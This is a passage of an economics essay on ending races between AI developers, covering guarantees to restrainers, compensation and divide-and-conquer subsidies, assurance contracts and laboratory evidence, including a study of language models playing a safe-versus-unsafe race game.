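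The fine and the compensation can differ in size because they serve different purposes. A fine of 3 with no compensation lowers the racer's payoff from 11 to 8, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game but does not remove the fear of restraining alone. An outside guarantor could then remove that fear by promising 5, and this time it would not have to pay.

Making the racer pay the compensation also removes the incentive to collude. If the money comes from outside and b = 11, two developers could profit jointly from any guarantee above 7 by arranging for one of them to race. If the racer pays the other developer, the payment adds nothing to their joint total.

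The tax on early withdrawers in Diamond and Dybvig's bank model works on the same principle. In *The Global Climate Game*, Heijmans (2022) applies a similar idea to countries or firms choosing between fossil fuels and a renewable technology that gets cheaper as more of them use it. He designs a subsidy that depends on how many others adopt, which makes adopting the best choice whatever others do and costs nothing once everyone adopts. Because the subsidy could be expensive if some held out, he adds a version that combines taxes with subsidies and always balances its budget.

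The developers might arrange the payments themselves. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, describes two-stage "compensation mechanisms" in which the parties first name payments to one another and then choose what to do. In a simple version for the prisoner's dilemma, each party makes a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating.

Suppose each developer offers to pay the other 5 for restraining. If both restrain, the payments cancel and each keeps 9. A developer that races against a restrainer pays 5 and receives nothing, so it gets 6 and the restrainer gets 5. These are the same four payoffs as in the last table, but without an outside guarantor. When James Andreoni and Varian tested this version in the laboratory, players quickly settled on cooperation.

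Developers in Varian's scheme need to know each other's payoffs fairly well, or they will offer too little. Someone must also enforce payment. A court can do that between two companies in one country, and a deposit made in advance might do it elsewhere, but a state that has just won a decisive lead has little reason to give part of it up. The promise is also worthless to a restrainer if the racer's system causes a catastrophe.

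### Covering some developers first

With two developers in an assurance game, guaranteeing one is enough for both to restrain. Full cover makes restraint dominant for the first developer. If the second knows about the guarantee and believes that the first trusts it, the second can work out that the first will restrain. It then restrains too, without cover of its own, because it prefers a payoff of 9 to one of 7.

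With five developers, the number that need cover depends on how much each additional restrainer reassures the rest. In the hardest case, a single racer makes restraint fail for everyone else. A developer with no guarantee then needs to be 67 percent sure that all four rivals will restrain, which means being about 90 percent sure of each one if it judges them independently. A guarantee of 3 to every developer would lower the confidence needed in each rival to 76 percent. To remove all doubt, the guarantor must give full cover to four of the five, since none of those four can otherwise be sure that the others will restrain, while the fifth can rely on the four that are covered.

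A developer often loses less by restraining when more of its rivals restrain. Suppose each of five developers loses 4 if it restrains alone and 1.5 less for each rival that joins it, so that it gains 2 if all four rivals join. The guarantor can put the developers in order and cover what each would lose if it restrained along with only those before it. The first needs a guarantee of 4, the second 2.5 and the third 1, and the last two need nothing.

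Economists call this approach divide and conquer. Segal's *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003) analyses what happens when an organiser cannot count on people to coordinate on the outcome it prefers. Halac's *Contracting for Coordination* (2024) illustrates the result with two people who each lose 1 if both act and 2 if only one acts. Paying each of them 1 makes joint action an equilibrium, but joint inaction is still an equilibrium too. Paying one of them 2 and the other 1 leaves joint action as the only equilibrium, so the cheapest reliable scheme pays two identical people different amounts. Eyal Winter reached a similar conclusion in 2004 about bonuses for members of a team.

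In Segal's setting the organiser pays people for their own action whatever the others do, so it spends the full 3. If payments could depend on both actions, it could promise each person 1 for joint action and 2 for acting alone, which would cost 2. Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem gives the same cost. The difference is larger in the five-developer example, where unconditional payments to the first three would cost 7.5 every time, while guarantees that pay only when others race would cost nothing if all five restrained. A guarantor can offer such guarantees only if it can see what every developer is doing.

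The order in which a guarantor reassures developers may also matter. Halac gives an example with two investors, one twice as large as the other, in a project whose chance of success grows with the money invested. Reassuring the large investor first costs 0.4 and reassuring the small one first costs 0.5, because the large investor's money does more to make the project safe for the other. Similarly, a guarantor would probably do best to start with the developer whose racing the others fear most. This may be politically awkward, since the leader would get the most generous promise.

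Divide-and-conquer offers have to be public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that such offers can work when everyone sees them. Such offers cannot arise in equilibrium when they are private and a person who receives a surprising offer doesn't change their beliefs about what others have received.

Unequal treatment may not be necessary, though. In *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, Heijmans (2023) finds that when players are slightly uncertain about the payoffs, the best subsidies are equal for identical players and do not make the subsidized choice dominant for anyone. Each subsidy makes the other players a little more confident, and these effects build on one another. He also warns that overly aggressive intervention might itself cause coordination to fail. According to a later version of the paper, the cost of equal treatment approaches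 that of the cheapest unequal scheme when the players are alike.

Laboratory evidence favours the equal approach so far. *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure* (Heijmans and Suetens, 2025) compares divide-and-conquer subsidies with subsidies that make the good equilibrium risk dominant. In theory, the cheapest schemes of both types cost the same. In the experiments, the risk-dominance subsidies produced more coordination or cost less. One plausible reason is that divide and conquer relies on later players reasoning correctly about earlier ones.

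Covering only a few participants can still work. Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011) gave two of the six players in each group a partial subsidy, which usually improved coordination and raised total payoffs. The published version, *The Role of Subsidies in Coordination Games with Interconnected Risk*, adds that the four unsubsidised players came to expect more cooperation and cooperated more. When the experimenters withdrew the subsidy, most groups kept cooperating in games about reducing a risk, but cooperation declined in games with certain payoffs. Restraint in AI is partly about reducing a risk, so a temporary guarantee might have a lasting effect, though an experiment with groups of six and small sums is weak evidence for this.

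### Fear and temptation in the laboratory

The guarantee of 5 failed when b was 11 because it removed the fear of restraining alone but not the temptation to free-ride. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, tested a remedy for each motive, using games in which a group gets a shared benefit if enough members pay for it. A money-back guarantee returned contributions if the effort failed, and enforced contribution made everyone pay if it succeeded.

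An invented example shows what each remedy changes. Five people have 5 each, and everyone receives 10 if at least three give up their 5. Each cell shows what a person ends up with if they give up the money and if they keep it.

| Others who give | No remedy | Money back | Enforced contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 5 | 5 or 5 | 0 or 5 |
| 2 | 10 or 5 | 10 or 5 | 10 or 5 |
| 3 or 4 | 10 or 15 | 10 or 15 | 10 or 10 |

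The money-back guarantee changes only the first row, where the effort fails, and enforced contribution changes only the last, where it succeeds without the person's help. Dawes and colleagues found that enforced contribution raised contributions much more than the money-back guarantee did, so removing the temptation to free-ride helped more than removing the fear of contributing to a failed effort.

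The payoffs suggest why. Under enforced contribution, people who expect the others to give gain nothing by holding back, because they end up with the same amount either way if the group succeeds. Any fear that too few will give fades as they grow more confident in the others. Under a money-back guarantee, confidence can make people hold back, because if they think the guarantee will persuade everyone else to give, they can expect to earn 15 by keeping their money instead of 10 by giving it (last row).

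Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, also tested the motives separately, with 12 groups of five people who each played three versions of such a game over many rounds. Both fear and temptation held contributions down. List and Lucking-Riley (2002), reviewing experiments that compared games with and without refunds, report that a promised refund helped in both of these studies and in a third by Mark Isaac, James Walker and David Schmidtz. So protecting contributors against the loss they fear helps somewhat even when temptation remains, and the results differ mainly on how much.

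In the middle row, where exactly two others give, a person does better by giving even without a remedy, so these games are not pure prisoner's dilemmas. Abele and Stasser argue more generally, in *Continuous versus Step-Level Public Good Games*, that games with a threshold break assumptions researchers usually make about public goods. A developer whose restraint would tip the balance is in that middle row, but while one large developer keeps racing, there may be no such developer.

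Refunds may remove only part of the fear. Kurzban et al. (2001) separate the fear of wasting a contribution from the fear of contributing while others free ride, and a refund addresses only the first. A guarantee to a lone restrainer goes further because it pays out whenever a rival races, but the restrainer still sees the racer collect 11. If developers care about their relative position, a payment of 5 will not be enough, and a tempted developer who expects a guaranteed rival to hold back has one more reason to race.

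## Whether the AI race is a game that a guarantee can fix

A guarantee is enough to end a race only if a is above b, meaning developers would hold back once they felt safe. In the examples so far, the order of a and b was an assumption. Several recent papers try to derive the order from how AI development works, and they reach different conclusions.

### Two firms and a safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. While the frontier is at or below the level safety research has reached, no disaster can happen. Once the frontier is above that level, one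 can happen at any time, and its probability per unit of time (the hazard) can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit rises at a proportional rate α with each unit of its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with each unit of its rival's. If both firms advance together, their profits grow at the rate α − β.

Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level advance in step with safety research, or pause until it catches up if they have gone a little past it. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader at some point pauses to let it. Which strategy is an equilibrium depends on the hazard:

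- below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are;
- above (1 − g)α, only pacing is.

A firm gives up 1 − g of progress by slowing down. When both firms slow down, each loses only α − β per unit of progress given up, because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss. A leader that slows down alone loses α per unit. In the middle region, the danger is therefore large enough to justify slowing down together but too small to justify slowing down alone.

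One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations has α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety line. The table shows a firm's expected future profit, as a multiple of its current profit, if two firms start on the line and each keeps to one speed forever.

| Hazard | Both pace (a) | Races, rival paces (b) | Both race (c) | Paces, rival races (d) |
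|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the racing equilibrium isn't bad for them, though it may be for everyone else. A guarantee is useless here because the firms don't want the outcome it would protect. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit, and they note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily.

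At 1.2, a firm does better by pacing if its rival paces, so a is above b and a guarantee could work. The guarantee may be unnecessary, since a firm with a small lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never stops.

In the middle row, pacing is stable only because if one firm started racing, its rival would immediately race too. The first firm would then get 0.345, less than the 0.400 it gets by pacing. The row looks like a prisoner's dilemma because racing would bring the firm 0.417 if its rival kept pacing permanently. Fudenberg and Koh also show, for more general profits, that permanent joint pacing can be an equilibrium exactly when both firms prefer it to a permanent race, as long as the hazard stays below the upper boundary.

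This creates a problem for the simplest kind of guarantee, in which a guarantor pays a restrainer to keep restraining while its rival races. In the middle row the payment would be a little under 0.09, but it would remove the threat that kept the rival from racing. The rival could then race and get its 0.417. It would be safer to compensate the restrainer for the ground it lost before it noticed the rival racing, and leave it free to race again. That loss can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead slows to let its rival draw level, finds that the rival won't slow, and resumes racing. It ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

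A firm that pauses alone also gets some protection from its rival's self-interest. The pause leaves the rival alone at the frontier, where a disaster would end its profits too. The rival may therefore choose to wait for safety research, which benefits the paused firm. Each firm can count on this in turn, and Fudenberg and Koh apply the argument repeatedly to derive a minimum payoff that a firm gets in every equilibrium and a ceiling on the probability of disaster. The result requires that the firms start level on the safety line, that safety research moves at more than half of racing speed and that firms discount the future heavily enough. Where it applies, d is higher than it looks, even without a guarantor.

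Hidden progress weakens these results. In a second version of the model, rivals see a firm's internal capability only after a fixed delay, when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead during the delay and keeps it afterwards. With the numbers in the middle row, pacing stops being an equilibrium once the delay exceeds about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Above the upper boundary, pacing remains an equilibrium however long the delay, and below the lower boundary it fails at every delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay. In the middle region, a shorter delay could make restraint stable where a payment to the restrainer would not.

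Faster safety research also helps, because a firm then gives up less by keeping pace with it. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 would be well inside the region where only pacing is an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero on the line and grows steadily with distance, even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. When the frontier is already far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to race forever because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long, so a guarantee that arrives late may go unused.

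### A catastrophe that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is much more pessimistic. In its model, two rivals are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all the intellectual work people do, and each must decide when to deploy it. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, each side loses D. The side that deploys second gets a share S of the value.

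The first to deploy expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other side expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever V is above

V* = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

With the invented values I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 500, V = 100 and no prize for the loser, the first to deploy expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and the loser expects −100. Deploying first is therefore better by 70. A catastrophe ten times as bad would change the two results to −930 and −1,000, but the difference would still be 70. Deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above 137.5, but the rivals will rush to deploy whenever V is above 12.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", which widens as D grows.

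This comparison assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy. If neither deploys, each gets 0, which is better than −30. Two rivals in the suicide region who trusted each other would therefore both wait, to avoid the catastrophe. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate. Tan considers voluntary pause agreements unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

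A guarantee would change the payoffs, but it would have to be very large. The loser needs to be better off by 70 on average, and a guarantor can pay only if the system is safe, since an unsafe one may leave nobody to pay. The payment in the safe case would therefore have to be 87.5, when the whole prize is worth 100. Hardly anyone but the winner could afford that.

Sharing the prize requires a payment half as large, because each unit given to the loser is also taken from the winner. In the example, giving the loser 44 percent would make both sides indifferent about who deploys first. A loser's share of 25 percent would raise the threshold V* from 12.5 to 25, and a share of 40 percent would raise it to 62.5. With equal shares, no prize is large enough to justify deploying first. A windfall clause, which commits a winner to share its gains, is one way to raise S.

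Tan also considers a penalty that only the deployer pays, which doesn't cancel out. To make a developer as careful as someone who counted both sides' losses, the penalty would have to be 2D. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much against a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller deposit, which developers would forfeit if they deployed a system without a safety certificate, would still help. Once V is above 137.5, deploying is the better choice even against a rival that waits. A guarantee to the loser is then not enough, and the deployer must bear some cost.

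If a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a greater fear of catastrophe makes it deploy sooner. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. Letting the rival deploy would then raise the chance of losing 500 by 10 percentage points, so the advantage of going first grows from 70 to 120. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race by frightening people.

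### Before the race and during it

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that spends less effort on reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first, and it gets a larger payoff. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived danger of acceleration, both tend to accelerate. If the danger is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes stable.

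A simplified example shows why this can be true alongside Tan's result. Suppose two countries are racing, and being first is worth 20 while being second is worth nothing. If both make the same choice, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, it always wins. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm of 5 or 15.

| Expected harm | Both restrain | Accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Restrains alone |
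|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | −5 | −15 |

The fear of restraining alone is 10 in both rows because a country whose rival accelerates suffers the harm whatever it does, which is Tan's cancellation. The temptation falls from 5 to −5 because a country whose rival restrains would bring the danger on itself by accelerating. The two papers differ on which comparison a developer faces. In Tan's, a developer expects its rival to deploy, while in Abraham and colleagues', a country may hope its rival will hold back.

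Rising danger therefore removes the temptation to race while others hold back but leaves the fear of holding back alone, which is the situation a guarantee is designed for. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think states are already in this situation. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy so much that states should prefer to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a race model to include risks that accumulate over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

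These arguments mostly treat the rivals as equals. Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a laggard, and describe four possible "worlds". In one, both states pause without needing reassurance. In "trust", both would pause if they trusted each other, and a guarantee could supply the missing trust. In "preemption", racing is the only stable outcome, typically because the two are nearly level. In "subversion", the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A guarantee to the leader would then have to pay out for as long as the laggard kept racing, and it would not change the laggard's motive.

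### An experiment with a prize and a risk

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race for money. Of the 471 participants they recruited online, 340 finished. Each represented a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points that round whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, which made it nine rounds long on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.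 The loser faced no such risk.

Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent, though the researchers had predicted more caution at 90 than at 60. Participants' risk-taking in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. After a rival played Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe reply roughly doubled.

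The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, players further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern was the opposite. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

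A simplified version of the game, in which each player always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe, makes it possible to calculate a guarantee. Two Safe players expect 59 points each, which is half the prize plus 1 point for each of nine rounds. A lone Safe player gets no prize and only 5.4 points. At a maximum risk of p, a lone Unsafe player expects 121.6(1 − p) points and two Unsafe players expect 68(1 − p) each. Both players choosing Safe and both choosing Unsafe are equilibria when p is between 0.515 and 0.921.

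| Maximum risk p | Both Safe (a) | Unsafe alone (b) | Both Unsafe (c) | Safe alone (d) | Fear, c − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 55.8 |
| 0.3 | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | 42.2 |
| 0.6 | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 21.8 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

At 0.6, a player whose rival plays Safe does better by playing Safe too (59 points against 48.6). The only reason not to play Safe is the fear of being the only one who does, and a guarantee of just over 21.8 points removes that fear.

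At 0.3, a guarantee of 43 would remove the fear but not the temptation, since a player whose rival is Safe gets 85.1 by racing and 59 by restraining. One player would race while the other collected the guarantee. Getting both to restrain would also require a penalty of more than 26.1 points for a lone racer, or a reward of more than 26.1 points to each player for joint restraint. At 0.1, it would be strange to want joint restraint for the players' sake, because they do better when both race (61.2) than when both restrain.

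Even the result at a risk level of 0.6 is fragile, because real participants could change their choices between rounds. A player whose opponent is always Safe can choose Unsafe once, stay Safe afterwards and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, this strategy has a 6.7 percent chance of losing everything and is worth about 103 points, far more than 59. When Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the rival's last move, unconditional safety is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they tested. At 0.6, the only equilibria have both players racing in almost every round. At 0.9, the equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy the rival.

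The cause is that the whole prize goes to whoever is half a step ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a small lead earns a firm only a little more, so a brief burst of speed is worth much less. A guarantee that works when rewards rise gradually may fail when a tiny lead wins everything. The loser also faces no danger in the experiment, whereas a catastrophe in Tan's model harms the loser too. If the setback struck both players, the guarantee needed at 0.9 would be about 6 points instead of 1.4.

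### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with language models as the players. Humans had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. The seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano at 54. Most models showed a narrow range of behaviour, while people covered nearly the full range. Grouping similar sequences of play produced eleven patterns. Humans used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

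It is doubtful that the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral letters or changed the story around the game. Simulated players would be an easy way to try out different guarantees, but on this evidence their response might depend as much on the wording of the offer as on its size.

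### Finding out which game developers are in

Developers don't publish their payoffs, but outsiders could measure some of the things that matter in the models. One is how much a company's revenue falls when a rival releases a better system, compared with how much it rises when the company improves its own. A large drop widens the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms would slow together but not alone. Another is how well the second and third companies do after losing the lead. If they keep earning good profits for years, the loser's share is well above zero and the pressure to deploy first is weaker than Tan fears. The delay before rivals discover a company's internal progress also matters, and an evaluator inside the companies could measure it.

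Roussel and colleagues instead cite a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They take this and similar evidence as a sign that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Public concern may push governments towards restraint, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a company would gain by racing while its rivals held back.

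How developers act when a rival slows down is better evidence of which game they are in. If one company delays a training run and the others use the time to pull ahead, the temptation to get ahead is probably part of the reason, though they may also doubt that the delay is real. A guarantor could test this by offering the guarantee together with a penalty for racing while others verifiably hold back. A developer in an assurance game would lose nothing by accepting, because it would not want to race while others held back. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would want the guarantee but object to the penalty. A developer might also object because it distrusted whoever would decide whether it had been racing, so the offer would reveal more if the developers chose the judge themselves.

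## Assurance contracts: pledges that bind only if enough others sign

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign. If too few do, the signers owe nothing. The contract is meant to keep anyone from having to restrain AI development alone, and it needs no guarantor, so nobody has to wonder whether one can pay.

### The mayor's offers

Tabarrok explains the mechanism with a town that needs a six-foot dike, where a person who works while the others stay home wastes 100 in effort. The mayor asks everyone willing to help to come to the town hall, and promises that work will start only if enough people come to finish the dike in time. This prevents wasted effort, but a person who expects plenty of volunteers still does better by staying home. The mayor then changes the offer so that the town will build the dike only if everyone agrees to help, which means that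 anyone who stays home will have no dike to benefit from.

Each cell shows what a townsperson ends up with by helping and by staying home.

| The mayor's rule | The others stay home | The others help |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | −100 or 0 | 900 or 950 |
| Work starts if enough people sign | 0 or 0 | 900 or 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs | 0 or 0 | 900 or 0 |

Two AI developers could use the mayor's last rule. If both sign, both restrain and get 9 each; otherwise both keep racing and get 4 each. Neither can end up restraining alone or racing against a restrainer, so at this stage it doesn't matter whether the payoff from racing against a restrainer is 7 or 11. Where a guarantee could secure restraint from only one developer, a contract that needs both signatures would secure it from both, as long as they keep their word.

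The bad outcome has not gone away, however. If nobody else signs, a townsperson gets 0 by signing and 0 by not signing, so nobody signing is still an equilibrium. So is any outcome in which at least two people refuse. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria for a town of 25, and the town builds the dike in only one of them. (The count wrongly includes the 25 cases with a single holdout, who would gain by signing, but this hardly matters.)

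Lee (2012), in *Gaining Assurances*, is more optimistic about the same kind of payoffs. Lee's main example is Groupon, a website that sold discount vouchers only if enough people bought them. In a version with two customers, each can pay 10 for a voucher worth 40, which is valid only if both buy. If the website kept the money from failed deals, a customer should buy only if they thought the other at least 25 percent likely to buy. Because the website charges nobody when a deal fails, Lee concludes that buying is the clear choice. That is right unless a customer sees no chance that the other will buy, in which case they have no reason to prefer either option.

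A small cost of signing is then enough to decide the matter. Suppose the walk to the town hall costs 9. Anyone who expects the pledge to fail will stay home, and only two equilibria are left, one in which everybody signs and one in which nobody does. Still, the confidence people need is low. Signing is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 percent chance that everyone else will sign, compared with 10 percent if the 100 were at risk. In a town of 25, a 1 percent chance means being about 83 percent sure of each neighbour, judged independently. Among five frontier developers, being 32 percent sure of each rival would do. Assurance contracts therefore suit small groups better than large ones. (Tabarrok's own remedy is to pay signers a bonus if the pledge fails.)

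### Choosing the threshold

Requiring every signature ends free riding, but it lets any one developer block the pledge by refusing. An invented example with five developers shows the drawback of a lower threshold. When a developer restrains, it loses 5, and every developer, including itself, gains 3. Restraining therefore leaves a developer 2 worse off than racing, whatever the others do, so racing is the dominant strategy. If the pledge fails, everyone races and gets 0.

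| Signatures needed | Each signer gets | Each developer outside gets | Refusals the pledge can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | (nobody is outside) | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

With a threshold of four, none of the four signers wants to withdraw, because the pledge would fail and each would get 0 instead of 7. But each would rather be the fifth developer, which gets 12 without signing. All five may therefore delay signing, each hoping to be the one that doesn't have to. Tabarrok shows that in equilibrium exactly as many people sign as the contract needs, but the theory doesn't determine who they will be.

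Laboratory groups face the same trade-off. Ramzi Suleiman and Amnon Rapoport (1992) gave each member of a five-person group five tokens and varied how many the group had to contribute. Raising the target from 10 tokens to 20 increased contributions from 53 to 73 percent of the tokens but lowered the groups' success rate from 85 to 39 percent. When the same researchers later gave members unequal numbers of tokens, groups reached the higher target only 12 percent of the time. Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker, who studied the assurance problem in 1989, also found that higher thresholds drew more contributions but failed more often. Over repeated rounds, the extra contributions disappeared but groups kept missing the thresholds. Since frontier developers are about as unequal as Suleiman and Rapoport's later groups, they may well fail to meet a demanding threshold.

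### The streetlight

In the dike example, people either help or don't. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) lets people choose how much to offer, and its result is hopeful. For example, neighbours might offer money towards a streetlight. A collector buys the light if the offers cover the cost and returns the money if they don't.

Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Any pair of offers that adds up to exactly 1, with neither above 0.6, is an equilibrium. Both offering nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither neighbour would pay the whole cost alone. But Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible people would not settle on offering nothing. Nobody would offer more than 0.6, since offering 0.6 is never worse and sometimes better. Each neighbour can therefore work out that the light will not be funded unless they offer at least 0.4 themselves.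 Raising a lower offer to 0.4 risks nothing, because the collector returns the money if the total falls short. If both reason this way, the only equilibria left are those in which they get the light.

In general, when people reason like this, the group buys the light whenever it is worth more to them in total than it costs. Nobody pays more than the light is worth to them, and no subgroup could do better by acting on its own.

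The argument assumes that making an offer costs nothing. If it costs even a little, a neighbour who expects the other to offer nothing does best to offer nothing too. The argument also assumes that everybody knows what the light is worth to everybody else. Bagnoli and Lipman call this a very strong assumption, though the result still holds with small amounts of uncertainty. With more uncertainty, people may offer less and accept a higher risk of failure, hoping that others will make up the difference.

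The result also fails if the group can choose how much to provide. Suppose two neighbours each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7, and that one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. They should buy both, because the second adds 1.4 in value for 1.3 in cost. But one of them must be paying at least 1.15, and that neighbour can pay 1 less and lose only the second light, worth 0.7. Bagnoli and Lipman propose raising the money in rounds. The neighbours fund the first light, then collect for the second, and stop as soon as a round falls short. Anyone who holds back in a round then loses the light that round would have bought.

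Slowing AI development is also a matter of degree. Under a single pledge for a long slowdown, each signer is tempted to do a little less than its share. Under a series of short pledges, each conditional on the last, every signer has something definite to lose at each step. However, a series requires more sophisticated reasoning from signers, and Bagnoli and Lipman need stronger assumptions to show that it succeeds.

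### How often such pledges succeed

Early experiments supported Bagnoli and Lipman, but later groups have done less well. A 2000 survey by Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks put the usual success rate in threshold games at around 40 to 60 percent. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) concludes from the literature that money-back guarantees increase contributions but cannot reliably prevent groups from providing nothing. When groups try to fund several units at once, they capture an even smaller share of the possible gain, as the two-streetlight example would suggest.

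Real crowdfunding sites have similar success rates. Kickstarter charges backers only if a project reaches its target, and by the company's own count about two in five projects do. Some of the failed projects didn't deserve funding, as Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* acknowledges, so this figure can't show how often the mechanism fails to fund a good project. Laboratory experiments can, because the experimenter decides what each project is worth.

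Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, asked groups of ten participants to fund projects that cost 300 each and were always worth more than that to the group, about 600 on average. Members had two minutes to pledge, could see the running total, and got their money back if the group fell short. Under this plain assurance contract, groups funded only 74 of 170 projects, or 43.5 percent.

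Failed projects usually started slowly, raising 129 on average in the first minute, compared with 209 for successful ones. About 22 percent of members gave nothing to failed projects, compared with 9 percent for successful ones. Cason and colleagues prove that early pledges should not affect the chance of success if players care only about how much money is still needed. They conclude that people read a slow start as a sign that others are free riding, and so hold back.

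Fear of failure was only part of the problem. In 111 of the 170 campaigns, the group came so close to its target that one member would have gained by paying the rest alone, yet a third of these projects still failed. At that point each member can wait for someone else to pay, just as each developer would prefer to let four others sign a pledge that needs only four signatures.

A refund doesn't always help, either. In *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games*, Cartwright and Stepanova (2015) find that a refund makes groups more efficient only when members have little money relative to the target. They argue that it matters only where many groups would otherwise drift towards giving nothing. In *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, Gronberg, Coats and Grosskopf (2009) find that a full refund helps when everyone contributes at once,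 and that groups do better still when members contribute in turn. Taking turns lets people see that others have committed, which may partly replace the reassurance a refund gives.

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested refunds outside the laboratory. They wrote to 3,000 Florida households to raise money for six $3,000 computers for a university research centre, assigning 500 households to each computer. Half the letters promised a refund if the group missed its target. The share of the price already raised also varied between letters.

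The refund offer increased total donations by 21 percent but not the number of donors, which was 91 households with the offer and 92 without it. Two of the three refund campaigns missed their targets, and the centre sent the money back. The offer may have made little difference because the other letters said the centre would spend the money on running costs if it couldn't buy the computer, so a donation would not have been wasted.

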